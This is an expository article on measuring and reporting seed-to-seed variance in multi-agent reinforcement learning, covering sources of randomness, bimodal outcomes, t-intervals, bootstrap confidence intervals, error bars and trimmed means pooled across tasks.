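# Reporting run-to-run variance in multi-agent reinforcement learning: confidence intervals, error bars and violin plots

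## Why training the same agents twice gives different results

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The field's standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), gives warehouse robots, board and video games, self-driving cars and automated trading as applications. A researcher who trains the same agents twice, with the same code and settings, often gets two different results. Sometimes the difference is small, and sometimes the agents learn the task in one run but never learn it in the other. Anyone who reports such an experiment therefore has to train the agents several times and decide how to summarize the results. Depending on the summary, the same ten results can look like those of a mediocre method or of a good method that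 fails three times in ten.

The learning loop is much the same for one agent or many. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that rewarding actions become more likely. Play is divided into episodes, which end at a natural stopping point or a step limit, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a game is one episode and the only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.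 With several agents, the next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. Each agent may have its own return, or the whole team may share one.

A training run is one complete training of all the agents from fresh initial conditions. Each run gets one score, such as the team's mean return over a hundred evaluation episodes after training. The seed is the number that initializes a run's random number generators, and researchers usually repeat an experiment by changing only the seed.

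Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each agent it produces to one animal. The rats have much in common, but some are lazier than others, so running one rat through a maze isn't enough to judge the subspecies.

### Where the randomness comes from

Patterson and colleagues sort the causes of variation into nature (differences in how an agent starts out) and nurture (differences in the data it then encounters). Nature refers to the network's initial weights. The software usually sets these randomly before training, so two runs with different seeds start from different policies.

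Randomness enters training in several ways. Agents must explore by trying actions they do not currently rate best, and they commonly do this by acting at random with a probability that falls as training goes on. The environment may also be noisy, with random starting positions or actions that do not always take effect. Gradient sampling adds further randomness. Each adjustment of the weights follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change should improve performance. The algorithm estimates that direction from a limited sample of experience, often a random "minibatch" drawn from a large store, so a different sample gives a slightly different adjustment.

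In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) tested the effect of each source of randomness separately. Each run trained a single agent to play the Atari game Breakout by deep Q-learning, a method that trains a network to predict the return each action will bring. They first controlled every source of randomness, and five runs gave identical results throughout training. Then they trained groups of five agents, letting one source vary in each group. The standard deviation in the table measures how far the scores of individual runs lie from their mean.

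| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Arithmetic on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Environment noise | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

The ranking is unreliable. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and Nagarajan and colleagues could separate initial weights from processor arithmetic only at a lenient 10% significance level. When they scored each run by its best result instead of its last, the standard deviation for minibatch sampling rose from 8.9 to 33.0, largely because one run had briefly scored above 200. The environment group also played a harder game, in which the previous action was repeated a quarter of the time, so its low mean is unsurprising.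 The evidence is stronger that any one source of variation was enough to make runs differ.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to what they call a cascading effect. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data, so a tiny difference in the weights eventually leads to a different action, which produces different data and then a larger difference in the weights. Programs that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples have no such loop. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found that standard image classifiers varied much less across a hundred runs than single reinforcement learning agents did.

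Unlike the other sources of variation, processor arithmetic is not controlled by the seed. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order may vary between runs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to vastly different trained models.

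In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained a single stock-picking agent for the Taiwanese market five times, with the same seed on the same device. Its return relative to a benchmark ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%, a spread 70% as wide as the one they saw across a hundred different seeds. Some of that spread probably arises because the market amplifies small differences. In a related experiment, pairs of agents that had on average 13.67 of their 15 stocks in common still ended up as much as 311 percentage points apart. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning of language models, where the experimenters kept the seed and changed only how the software split each batch of data into smaller pieces. The update would have been the same in exact arithmetic, but rounding differences grew into large differences in behaviour.

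Researchers can make the arithmetic run in a fixed order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for this and warns that it can slow training and may not cover every operation. Lin and colleagues point out that fixing the order makes runs with the same seed repeatable but does not reduce the spread across seeds.

### What several learners add

Everything so far applies to a single agent. When several agents learn together, each agent's data also depend on how the others are changing. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should learn to play paper. But A is learning too, and once it moves away from rock, what B learned is out of date. The rules stay the same, but what B should learn keeps changing, which is usually called non-stationarity. Albrecht and colleagues list it among four main challenges of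 multi-agent learning, along with equilibrium selection, the question of which stable joint behaviour the agents end up in.

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put both matters into one model. For two agents, in slightly simplified notation, it reads:

```
θ₁(h+1) = g₁( θ₁(h),  f(s, a₁ + ξ, a₂ + ξ) + η,  a₁ + ξ ) + ζ
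θ₂(h+1) = g₂( θ₂(h),  f(s, a₁ + ξ, a₂ + ξ) + η,  a₂ + ξ ) + ζ
```

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two agents, and h is the number of updates. The agents' policies pick actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the function f gives the next state, and g₁ and g₂ are the learning rules. The random terms are ξ for exploration, η for noise in the environment and ζ for gradient sampling. The initial weights are the values of θ₁ and θ₂ at h = 0.

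Agent 1's next weights depend on agent 2's action, a₂ in the top line. That action depends on agent 2's weights, which agent 1 helped to shape one update earlier. A random change to either agent therefore affects the other and then feeds back to the first. In the long run, such a coupled system can settle at a fixed point, where the weights almost stop changing, or it can cycle. It can also be chaotic, so that two copies with almost the same weights drift ever further apart.

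Rudd-Jones and colleagues tell these cases apart by estimating a Lyapunov exponent λ. If two copies of the system start a small distance apart, that distance changes over time h roughly in proportion to e^(λh). A negative λ means the copies come together, a value near zero suggests a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive λ means the copies move apart. A second diagnostic, the correlation dimension, is about 0 when the system rests at a point and about 1 when it traces a loop.

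Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learning agents on small two-player games, with eight seeds for each. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the Lyapunov exponent λ was 0.039 and the dimension 1.154. At that rate, the gap between two nearby trajectories doubles about every 18 steps. They read the result as cycling, although by their own criteria a positive exponent is evidence of chaos, so the label is debatable. Either way, the agents had not settled, and the score of such a run can depend on when training stops. When the remaining exploration noise was removed, the agents did settle in the same game.

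Their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is more directly relevant to reporting. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. With one common exploration scheme, training ended at one of two fixed points, even though the game, learning rule and settings were the same.

### Two places to settle

The Stag Hunt is the simplest game that shows how this happens. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a choice between trust and a sure gain. Two hunters choose, without consulting each other, whether to hunt stag or hare. In the version Rudd-Jones and colleagues use, each gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare, and 0 if their choices differ.

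An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, since a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 0. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Training can therefore settle on either one, although hunting stag gives each hunter a higher payoff, 4 rather than 3.

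Which one do learners reach? Suppose agent 2 hunts stag with probability q. Agent 1 can then expect 4q from hunting stag and 3(1 − q) from hunting hare, and the two are equal at q = 3/7, about 0.43. If q is 0.45, stag pays 1.80 and hare 1.65, so agent 1 learns to hunt stag more often. If q is 0.40, stag pays 1.60 and hare 1.80, and agent 1 drifts towards hare. Agent 2 reasons in the same way about agent 1, which means that each agent's drift strengthens the other's. A pair that starts at 0.45 tends to end up hunting stag, and a pair that starts at 0.40 tends to end up hunting hare. If one agent starts above the threshold and the other below it, the outcome turns on which of them changes faster. (Exactly at 3/7 for both there is a third equilibrium, but the slightest push sends the agents away from it.)

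A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends in the same joint behaviour. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) plots the basins of the Stag Hunt on a square, with each side showing one agent's probability of hunting stag. The two stable equilibria sit in opposite corners, and a curve separates their basins. Ordinary policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher return, reached the stag corner from only 27.0% of a grid of starting points. The position of the boundary depends on the payoffs. If a lone hare hunter gets 2 instead of 0, as in the Stag Hunt of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), and the other payoffs stay as above, the threshold rises from 3/7 to 3/5, and hunting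 stag becomes harder to learn.

The seed sets the starting point, and noise from exploration and sampling can push a pair near the boundary across it. The scores then fall close to 4 or close to 3, with few in between. A handful of runs may miss one of these groups. In one two-agent environment of *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), seven seeds had drawn mostly from the upper of two clusters of returns, and the lower cluster appeared only when the experimenters added more seeds.

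Training several agents together does not always split the runs into distinct outcomes, though. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) reports twenty runs with groups of simulated fish, all of which ended with a total reward in a single, fairly wide band of roughly 100 to 160. Separately trained agents also do not always form habits that only their own partners can follow. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested for such habits by cross-play, which puts agents from different training runs together. Across five seeds, the driving agents did about as well with agents from other runs as with their own partners. Researchers cannot assume either pattern in advance and have to check the runs.

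### Ten runs and three questions

In an invented example, a research group trains a team of agents ten times, using a different seed each time, on a game scored from 0 to 100. The scores are 8, 10, 12, 88, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 and 96. Each dot below is one run.

```
  0–9    ●
 10–19   ●●
 20–29
 30–39
 40–49
 50–59
 60–69            <- mean, 67.4
 70–79
 80–89   ●
 90–100  ●●●●●●
```

Seven teams learned the game and averaged 92, while three failed and averaged 10. The mean across all ten runs is 67.4, more than 20 points from the closest score, 88.

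The squared differences between each score and the mean add up to 14,170.4. Dividing this by nine (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 39.7. Almost all of this comes from the gap between the two groups, since the standard deviation is 2.0 among the failures and 2.6 among the successes. The standard error, which measures how precisely the mean is known, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 39.7/√10, or 12.5.

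These scores are skewed, meaning that they have a longer tail on one side than on the other. The low scores are far below the median (the midpoint of the ordered scores), which is 90.5, some 23 points above the mean. The scores are also bimodal, meaning that they have two separate peaks, and this is the more useful description here. If the three weak runs had scored 60, 72 and 81, the ten scores would have formed one group with a tail, skewed but not bimodal. Real results can be skewed, bimodal or roughly normal (bell-shaped), as Tanaka and Mahmood show for single agents.

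A summary of the ten runs can answer three different questions:

- **What is the expected score?** This is the average over all the runs the group could ever make, and the best estimate of it is 67.4.
- **How precisely do the runs fix that average?** The standard error of 12.5 says that ten runs leave it quite uncertain.
- **What may a single new run give?** Going by these ten, it will probably land near 92, with perhaps three chances in ten of landing near 10.

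People often confuse the last two. If the group trained a thousand times and the pattern held, the standard error would fall to about 1.3, while the standard deviation would stay near 39.7 and three teams in ten would still fail. Patterson and colleagues stress that, with more runs, a measure of spread approaches its true value, while a measure of confidence in the mean, such as the standard error, shrinks towards zero. Tanaka and Mahmood complain that many studies report only the measure of confidence, so readers can miss how much runs vary. Someone comparing two algorithms may care mostly about the expected score, but someone who will train and deploy one team of robots needs to know what a single run may give.

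Researchers hold five main views on what to report first when summarising runs. Some favour the mean with a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the mean is. Others drop the highest and lowest scores and average the rest over many tasks, so that a few extreme results do not dominate. A third group emphasises the spread between runs and reports standard deviations or percentiles. A fourth shows every run or draws the whole distribution, for instance as a violin plot, whose width at each score shows the estimated density of runs there. A fifth identifies the joint behaviours that agents settle into and counts how many runs reached each one.

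## Reporting a mean with a confidence interval

Researchers who lead with the mean do so because it estimates the expected score of a new run. Someone who trains a hundred more teams like those in the ten-run example can expect about 6,740 points in total, a figure that no median or percentile gives. The mean also counts failures in proportion to how often they happen. If the failure rate in the example fell from three runs in ten to two, the expected score would rise from 67.4 to 75.6, while the median would hardly change.

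Means are also easy to compare. The difference between two methods' means is the expected difference between a run of one and a run of the other, which is not generally true of medians. A researcher can also calculate the uncertainty of a mean from the same runs that produced it. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) proposes rules for experiments in which the agents share a goal, including reporting performance on every task with a 95% confidence interval.

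### What the 95% refers to

The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, defined them by how a procedure performs over many repetitions. If the research group repeated its ten-run experiment a thousand times with new seeds and calculated a 95% interval by the same rule each time, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true mean (the expected score), provided the rule's assumptions hold.

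The 95% therefore describes the rule for computing intervals. Any one computed interval either contains the true mean or does not, and the calculation does not give the probability that it does. A researcher who wants that probability needs a Bayesian method, which also requires an assumption about which means were plausible before the experiment.

The interval also does not predict the results of single runs. One common method gives an interval of 39.0 to 95.8 for the example, and four of the ten runs lie outside it (8, 10, 12 and 96). Under ideal conditions, 83% of repeat experiments, not 95%, will produce a mean inside the first experiment's interval, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings. The share is below 95% because the second mean has its own error in addition to the first mean's error.

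Even experienced researchers misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% marked all six as false, and those with more experience did no better.

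### The t-interval

The usual formula starts from the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the mean of n scores. If runs are independent, the standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the true standard deviation across all possible runs. If the scores also follow a normal distribution with true mean μ, the observed mean M lies within 1.96 × σ/√n of μ in 95% of experiments.

Nobody knows σ, so researchers put the sample's own standard deviation, s, in its place. With few runs, s is itself unreliable. When it comes out too small, a range of 1.96 standard errors is too short. In 1908 a statistician writing under the name Student published the distribution of the ratio that results:

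```
t = (M − μ) / (s / √n)
```

Let t* be the number such that this ratio falls between −t* and t* in 95% of experiments. Multiplying by s/√n and solving for μ gives the t-interval:

```
M − t* × s/√n   ≤   μ   ≤   M + t* × s/√n
```

The multiplier t* depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level. The table gives t* for a 95% interval and the margin on each side of the mean when the standard deviation is 39.7, as in the example.

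| Runs | Multiplier t* | Standard error | Margin on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 22.9 | 98.6 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 12.5 | 28.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.962 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the ten runs, the interval is 67.4 ± 28.4, or 39.0 to 95.8. Using 1.96 as the multiplier would give 42.8 to 92.0. With ten normally distributed scores, intervals calculated this way contain the true mean about 92% of the time.

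With three runs, the formula can give an interval that includes impossible scores. If the group had made only the runs that scored 12, 90 and 94, the t-interval would stretch from −49 to 180 on a game scored from 0 to 100. The arithmetic is right, and the interval is this wide because three such different scores give little information about the mean. The group could cut the interval off at 0 and 100 without making it less reliable, because the true mean cannot lie outside those limits.

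### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. It treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the group could have made. For the ten-run example, the steps are:

1. Draw ten scores at random from the ten observed scores, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of these ten scores.
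3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 means and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

One such resample might be 10, 12, 88, 88, 91, 92, 92, 93, 96 and 96, with a mean of 75.8. It contains two failed runs where the original sample had three. Since successes all score about 92 and failures about 10, the mean of a resample depends almost entirely on how many failures it contains. That makes it possible to work out the result without a computer:

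| Failed runs drawn | Typical mean of the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 83.8 | 12.1% |
| 2 | 75.6 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 67.4 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 59.2 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 51.0 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 42.8 | 3.7% |
| 7 or more | 34.6 or less | 1.1% |

The 2.5th percentile falls among the resamples with six failures, and the 97.5th falls among those with none. Including the small differences within each group, the interval is 42.6 to 91.1.

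The upper end is sensitive to the number of resamples, because resamples without a failure make up 2.8% of the total, just above the 2.5% cutoff. With 1,000 resamples, that share would fall below 2.5% by chance in roughly one analysis in four, and the upper end would drop to about 85. With 10,000 resamples, this happens about one time in forty. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people who analyse the same data get nearly the same answer.

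Drawing more resamples adds no information about the agents. Hesterberg points out that the resampled means always centre on the observed mean, here 67.4, whatever the true mean is. If the original ten runs were unrepresentative, the resamples will be too.

### A valid interval for a mean that fits no run

The ten scores are not normally distributed, but the t-interval can still work for them. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normal even when the scores are not. The table of resamples shows this starting to happen with means of ten scores. The scores have two peaks with no scores between them, but the means have a single peak in the middle and become less frequent on either side.

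Suppose the proportions in the ten runs hold for all possible runs, so that 30% score about 10, the rest score about 92, and the true mean is 67.4. If the group repeated its experiment many times, no run would fail in 2.8% of experiments, and the t-interval would be a narrow band around 92 that misses the true mean. In another 1.1%, at least seven runs would fail, and the whole interval would lie below the true mean. The interval would contain the true mean in the remaining 96% of experiments, slightly more than the nominal 95%.

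The confidence interval describes uncertainty only about the mean, and here no run scores near the mean. With a hundred runs and the same pattern, the interval would shrink to about 60 to 75, and no run would score in that range.

In a real example from single-agent learning, Patterson and colleagues trained a thousand deep Q-learning agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group ended near −250. If every agent had ended at exactly −450 or −250, a mean of −425 would put one in eight in the better group.

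Patterson and colleagues consider it reasonable to report only the mean when most of the variation comes from a very noisy environment. They warn that when each trained agent has to behave acceptably, the mean can hide the ones that do not.

### How skewness pushes the errors to one side

The t-interval and the bootstrap both assume that the runs are independent. The t-interval also assumes that the ratio t has the same distribution as it would for normal scores. The bootstrap does not assume this, but it needs the sample to resemble the full range of possible runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide to comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, notes that a large enough sample may be hard to get in practice.

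Rare failures violate both assumptions. If only 5% of all possible runs in the example failed, the true mean would be 87.9, and 60% of ten-run experiments would contain no failure. In those experiments, the scores would be close together, so the t-interval would be narrow, centered near 92, and exclude 87.9. The nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true mean only about 40% of the time. Bootstrapping would not fix this, because it resamples only the observed runs and cannot add a failure that is missing from them.

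The scores have two peaks in both versions, so the problem is that this distribution is far more skewed, with a small, distant group of low scores that a sample of ten usually misses. Patterson and colleagues found this with deep Q-learning on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about one single-agent run in twenty did very badly. All ten runs in their sample were good, and both the t-interval and the percentile bootstrap missed the true mean. Small samples can mislead in the same way even without a known failure mode. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three runs on some tasks happened to score similarly and gave a tight interval that the next 17 contradicted.

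Skewness also makes the interval more likely to miss the true mean on one side than on the other. When a few runs score far below the rest, a sample with too few of them has a mean that is too high and a standard deviation that is too small, so its interval is too short to reach the true mean. A sample with too many bad runs has a low mean but a large standard deviation, so its interval is long and often still contains the true mean. Most intervals that miss therefore lie too high, which makes the method look better than it is. A long tail of unusually good runs has the opposite effect.

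The central limit theorem reduces this imbalance only slowly as the number of observations grows. Hesterberg examined 1,664 telephone repair times, most of them short and a few very long. Even with a sample that large, the t-interval would lie entirely below the true mean 3.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. For the exponential distribution, a standard example of a skewed distribution, it takes about 5,000 observations to bring the error rate on each side to between 2.25% and 2.75%. That standard is demanding, and an interval can be useful with far fewer observations, but the old rule of thumb that 30 are enough has little support when scores are skewed.

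People might expect a good interval to play down the extreme scores. Hesterberg shows that it should reach further towards the long tail, in case the sample contains too few scores from there. One correction moves the t-interval in that direction:

```
M + (s/√n) × ( κ(1 + 2t*²) ± t* ),     κ = skewness / (6√n)
```

Skewness here is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by s³. It is negative when the long tail is on the low side. For the ten runs it is −0.74, so κ is −0.039 and the whole interval moves down by 5.5 points.

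Hesterberg also describes an expanded percentile interval, which uses the same resamples as the ordinary bootstrap but takes percentiles further out. With ten observations, it runs from the 0.86th percentile to the 99.14th. Applied to the example, the four methods give:

| Method | 95% interval | Reach below the mean | Reach above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 39.0 to 95.8 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
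| Percentile bootstrap | 42.6 to 91.1 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| Expanded percentile | 35.1 to 92.4 | 32.3 | 25.0 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 33.5 to 90.3 | 33.9 | 22.9 |

The table omits the bootstrap t, the method that did best in Hesterberg's simulations, because it fails badly on these data. The bootstrap t calculates the ratio t for every resample and uses the spread of those values in place of Student's multiplier. It was clearly the most accurate method for exponential data, which have one long tail, but the data here form two separate groups, and 2.8% of the resamples contain no failure. Those resamples have a standard error below or close to 1 instead of 12.5, and ratios of about 25 or more, which puts the lower limit below −200.

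### Choosing between the t-interval and the bootstrap

Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to default to the bootstrap for most comparisons because it makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution. They note that it generally needs more runs to give a tight interval, and they would switch to the t-interval when a plot of the scores looks close to normal.

Hesterberg disagrees about small samples, arguing that the t-interval is better suited to them and the bootstrap to large ones, the reverse of what people tend to think. The percentile interval is too short for small samples, for two reasons. Resampling reproduces the spread of the observed scores around their own mean, which tends to be smaller than their spread around the true mean. It also makes no allowance for the uncertainty in the sample standard deviation s, which Student's multiplier does. With ten normally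 distributed scores, the percentile interval is about 18% shorter than the t-interval and misses the true mean 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%. Even for exponential data, the t-interval is more accurate up to 34 observations.

At ten runs or fewer, Hesterberg has the better argument. Patterson and colleagues' advice depends on inspecting the shape of the scores, and ten points give only a rough idea of it. A percentile interval from so few runs also looks narrower than it should, which is at odds with the drawback they mention. The documentation for *GraphNetz* (2026), a tool for comparing neural networks that process graphs, counts it as an advantage that the bootstrap interval is noticeably narrower with ten seeds when scores are skewed, but a narrower interval is better only if it still contains the true mean as often as it should.

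The case for the bootstrap is stronger with more runs, because its percentile intervals are less shortened and its partial correction for skewness matters more. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports percentile intervals from 50,000 resamples of 50 training seeds, enough seeds that the intervals are only slightly too short. Researchers who want to use resampling with only a few runs can use the expanded percentile interval, which outperformed the t-interval in Hesterberg's simulations on exponential data with seven or more observations. None of these methods can account for a kind of failure that is absent from the sample.

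### Standard-error bars

Many plots show the mean with a bar of one standard error on each side. For the ten runs, such a bar covers 54.9 to 79.9, while the 95% t-interval is more than twice as long. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the confidence level of a one-standard-error bar as 68% in large samples and only 58% with three observations. With ten it is 66%. (Patterson and colleagues put it at 50%, which appears to be a slip.)

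A bar might also show the standard deviation, which here would extend 39.7 points on each side. Since the same ten runs can produce bars of 12.5, 28.4 or 39.7 points, a plot with unlabelled bars is close to useless. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds in a single figure, standard deviations for computing times and 95% confidence intervals for training curves, and the caption identifies each.

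### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Readers often wrongly conclude that two methods do not differ because their intervals overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists made this mistake.

Suppose that methods A and B have ten independent runs each, with mean scores of 80 and 66 and a standard error of 4 for both. Their 95% t-intervals are about 71 to 89 and 57 to 75, which overlap between 71 and 75. To find out whether the methods differ, a researcher needs an interval for the difference itself:

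```
(M_A − M_B) ± t* × √(a + b),     a = s_A²/n_A,   b = s_B²/n_B

degrees of freedom = (a + b)² / ( a²/(n_A − 1) + b²/(n_B − 1) )
```

This is Welch's version of the t-interval, which allows the two methods to have different standard deviations. Here there are 18 degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier t* of 2.101. The standard error of the difference is √(16 + 16), or 5.66, so the interval is 14 ± 11.9, or 2.1 to 25.9. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level even though the separate intervals overlap.

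Checking whether the intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference between two means because it adds the two margins together, as if both means were likely to be off by the full amount in opposite directions. Independent errors partly cancel, so when the two standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one mean. With ten runs per method, the intervals stop overlapping when the means are about 4.5 standard errors apart, but a difference of about 3 is already significant. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* also gives 3 standard errors as a rule for judging plots by eye.

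If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant under the same assumptions, but overlapping intervals do not rule one out. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes close to reproducing a test at the 5% level.

Two methods may still differ in performance when the interval for the difference between their means includes zero. If both varied as much from run to run as the method in the ten-run example, with standard errors of 12.5, their means would have to differ by 37 points before the interval excluded zero, so a real advantage of 20 points could easily go undetected.

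The bootstrap can also produce an interval for the difference between two means. The researcher repeatedly resamples each method's runs separately and subtracts one mean from the other, then takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *How Many Random Seeds?* applies this bootstrap and Welch's test to two algorithms with five seeds each. The bootstrap interval for the difference in return ran from 259 to 1,564. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means were equal. Both calculations treat the two sets of runs as unrelated. If the methods were trained on the same seeds, analyzing the differences seed by seed may give a narrower interval.

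## Reporting a trimmed average pooled over many tasks

The intervals for the ten-run example are wide because they are computed from ten scores on one task. Researchers usually test a method on a suite of tasks, but they rarely have enough computing time for many runs of each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimate that five runs on each of 50 or so Atari games take more than 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. For studies with three to ten runs per task, they propose putting the scores from all tasks on one scale, pooling them, and reporting the mean of the middle half with a bootstrap interval. With ten runs on each of 26 games, that interval is computed from 260 scores.

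All of their experiments use single agents. Researchers in cooperative multi-agent learning took up the proposal a year later. A serious objection since then is that trimming can discard the failed runs a reader most needs to know about.

### From raw scores to an interquartile mean

Raw scores from different games cannot be averaged sensibly, because one game may pay out single points and another thousands. Normalisation rescales each task's scores between two reference points:

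```
x = (score − low) / (high − low)
```

For Atari games, the low point is usually the score of a random player and the high point that of an average human. If a random player gets 200 and a human 1,200, a run that scores 700 has a normalised score of 0.5. Normalised scores above 1 are common on some games.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of the pooled scores. With N runs on each of M tasks, the researcher sorts all N × M normalised scores, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Here is an invented case with three runs on each of four tasks:

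| Task | Normalised scores | Task mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.01, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 6.00, 7.50, 9.00 | 7.50 |

Trimming removes the lowest three of the twelve scores (0.01, 0.02 and 0.05) and the highest three, which all come from task D. The remaining six average 0.57. Runs are trimmed by score regardless of task, so the weakest run on task B drops out while the other two stay, and the best run on task A stays although the task as a whole went badly.

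### Why not the mean or the median?

The agent beats humans on only one task of four, yet the mean of its twelve scores is 2.17, more than twice the human level. A single task can inflate the mean on real benchmarks too. In a comparison on 55 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, nearly as much as human-level play on every game would.

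Researchers who saw this problem often switched to the median of the task means, here 0.56. That number depends only on tasks B and C, so the agent could score zero on task A, or a hundred on task D, without changing it. More generally, zero scores on nearly half the tasks can leave the median unchanged.

The median is also unreliable when each task has few runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to two or three hours of play, and then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the hundred. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with a hundred, which is more than a third of SPR's advantage over one of its competitors. Repeating the experiment does not average out this error, because it is a bias: the median of noisy task means differs,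 on average, from the median of the true means. Between three runs and a hundred, SPR's expected median shifted by 0.05 and its expected IQM by only 0.006.

They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had inflated by a fixed percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and 100 to establish a 10% improvement, but they needed far fewer runs with the IQM.

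The case against the median is strong, but the case against the mean depends more on the data. Trimming helps when the pooled scores have long tails, as when a few games produce enormous scores. On normally distributed data it discards useful information, so the IQM needs about 20% more scores than the mean for the same precision. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and report that the IQM performs well on Atari 100k.

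### Resampling within each task

The interval around the IQM comes from a stratified bootstrap, a version of the percentile bootstrap that resamples the runs of each task separately:

1. Normalise all the scores and arrange them in a table with one column per task and one row per run.
2. Calculate the IQM of the whole table. This is the reported estimate.
3. Resample each column separately, drawing N of its scores with replacement.
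4. Pool the N × M drawn scores and calculate their IQM.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 (Agarwal and colleagues do so 50,000 times) and take the middle 95% of the resulting IQMs as the interval.

Resampling runs within each task's column gives every task the same weight in every resample. Resampling from the whole pool would give some resamples more runs from easy tasks and others more from hard ones, so the interval would reflect differences between tasks as well as between runs.

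Pooling helps because three runs of one task can form only ten different resamples, while 26 such tasks can form 10²⁶ combinations. Lucky and unlucky draws on different tasks also tend to cancel out. Coverage tests are still needed to check whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

The interval describes how the result might change if somebody trained again on the same tasks. It leaves out uncertainty about how the method would do on other tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the tasks as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider.

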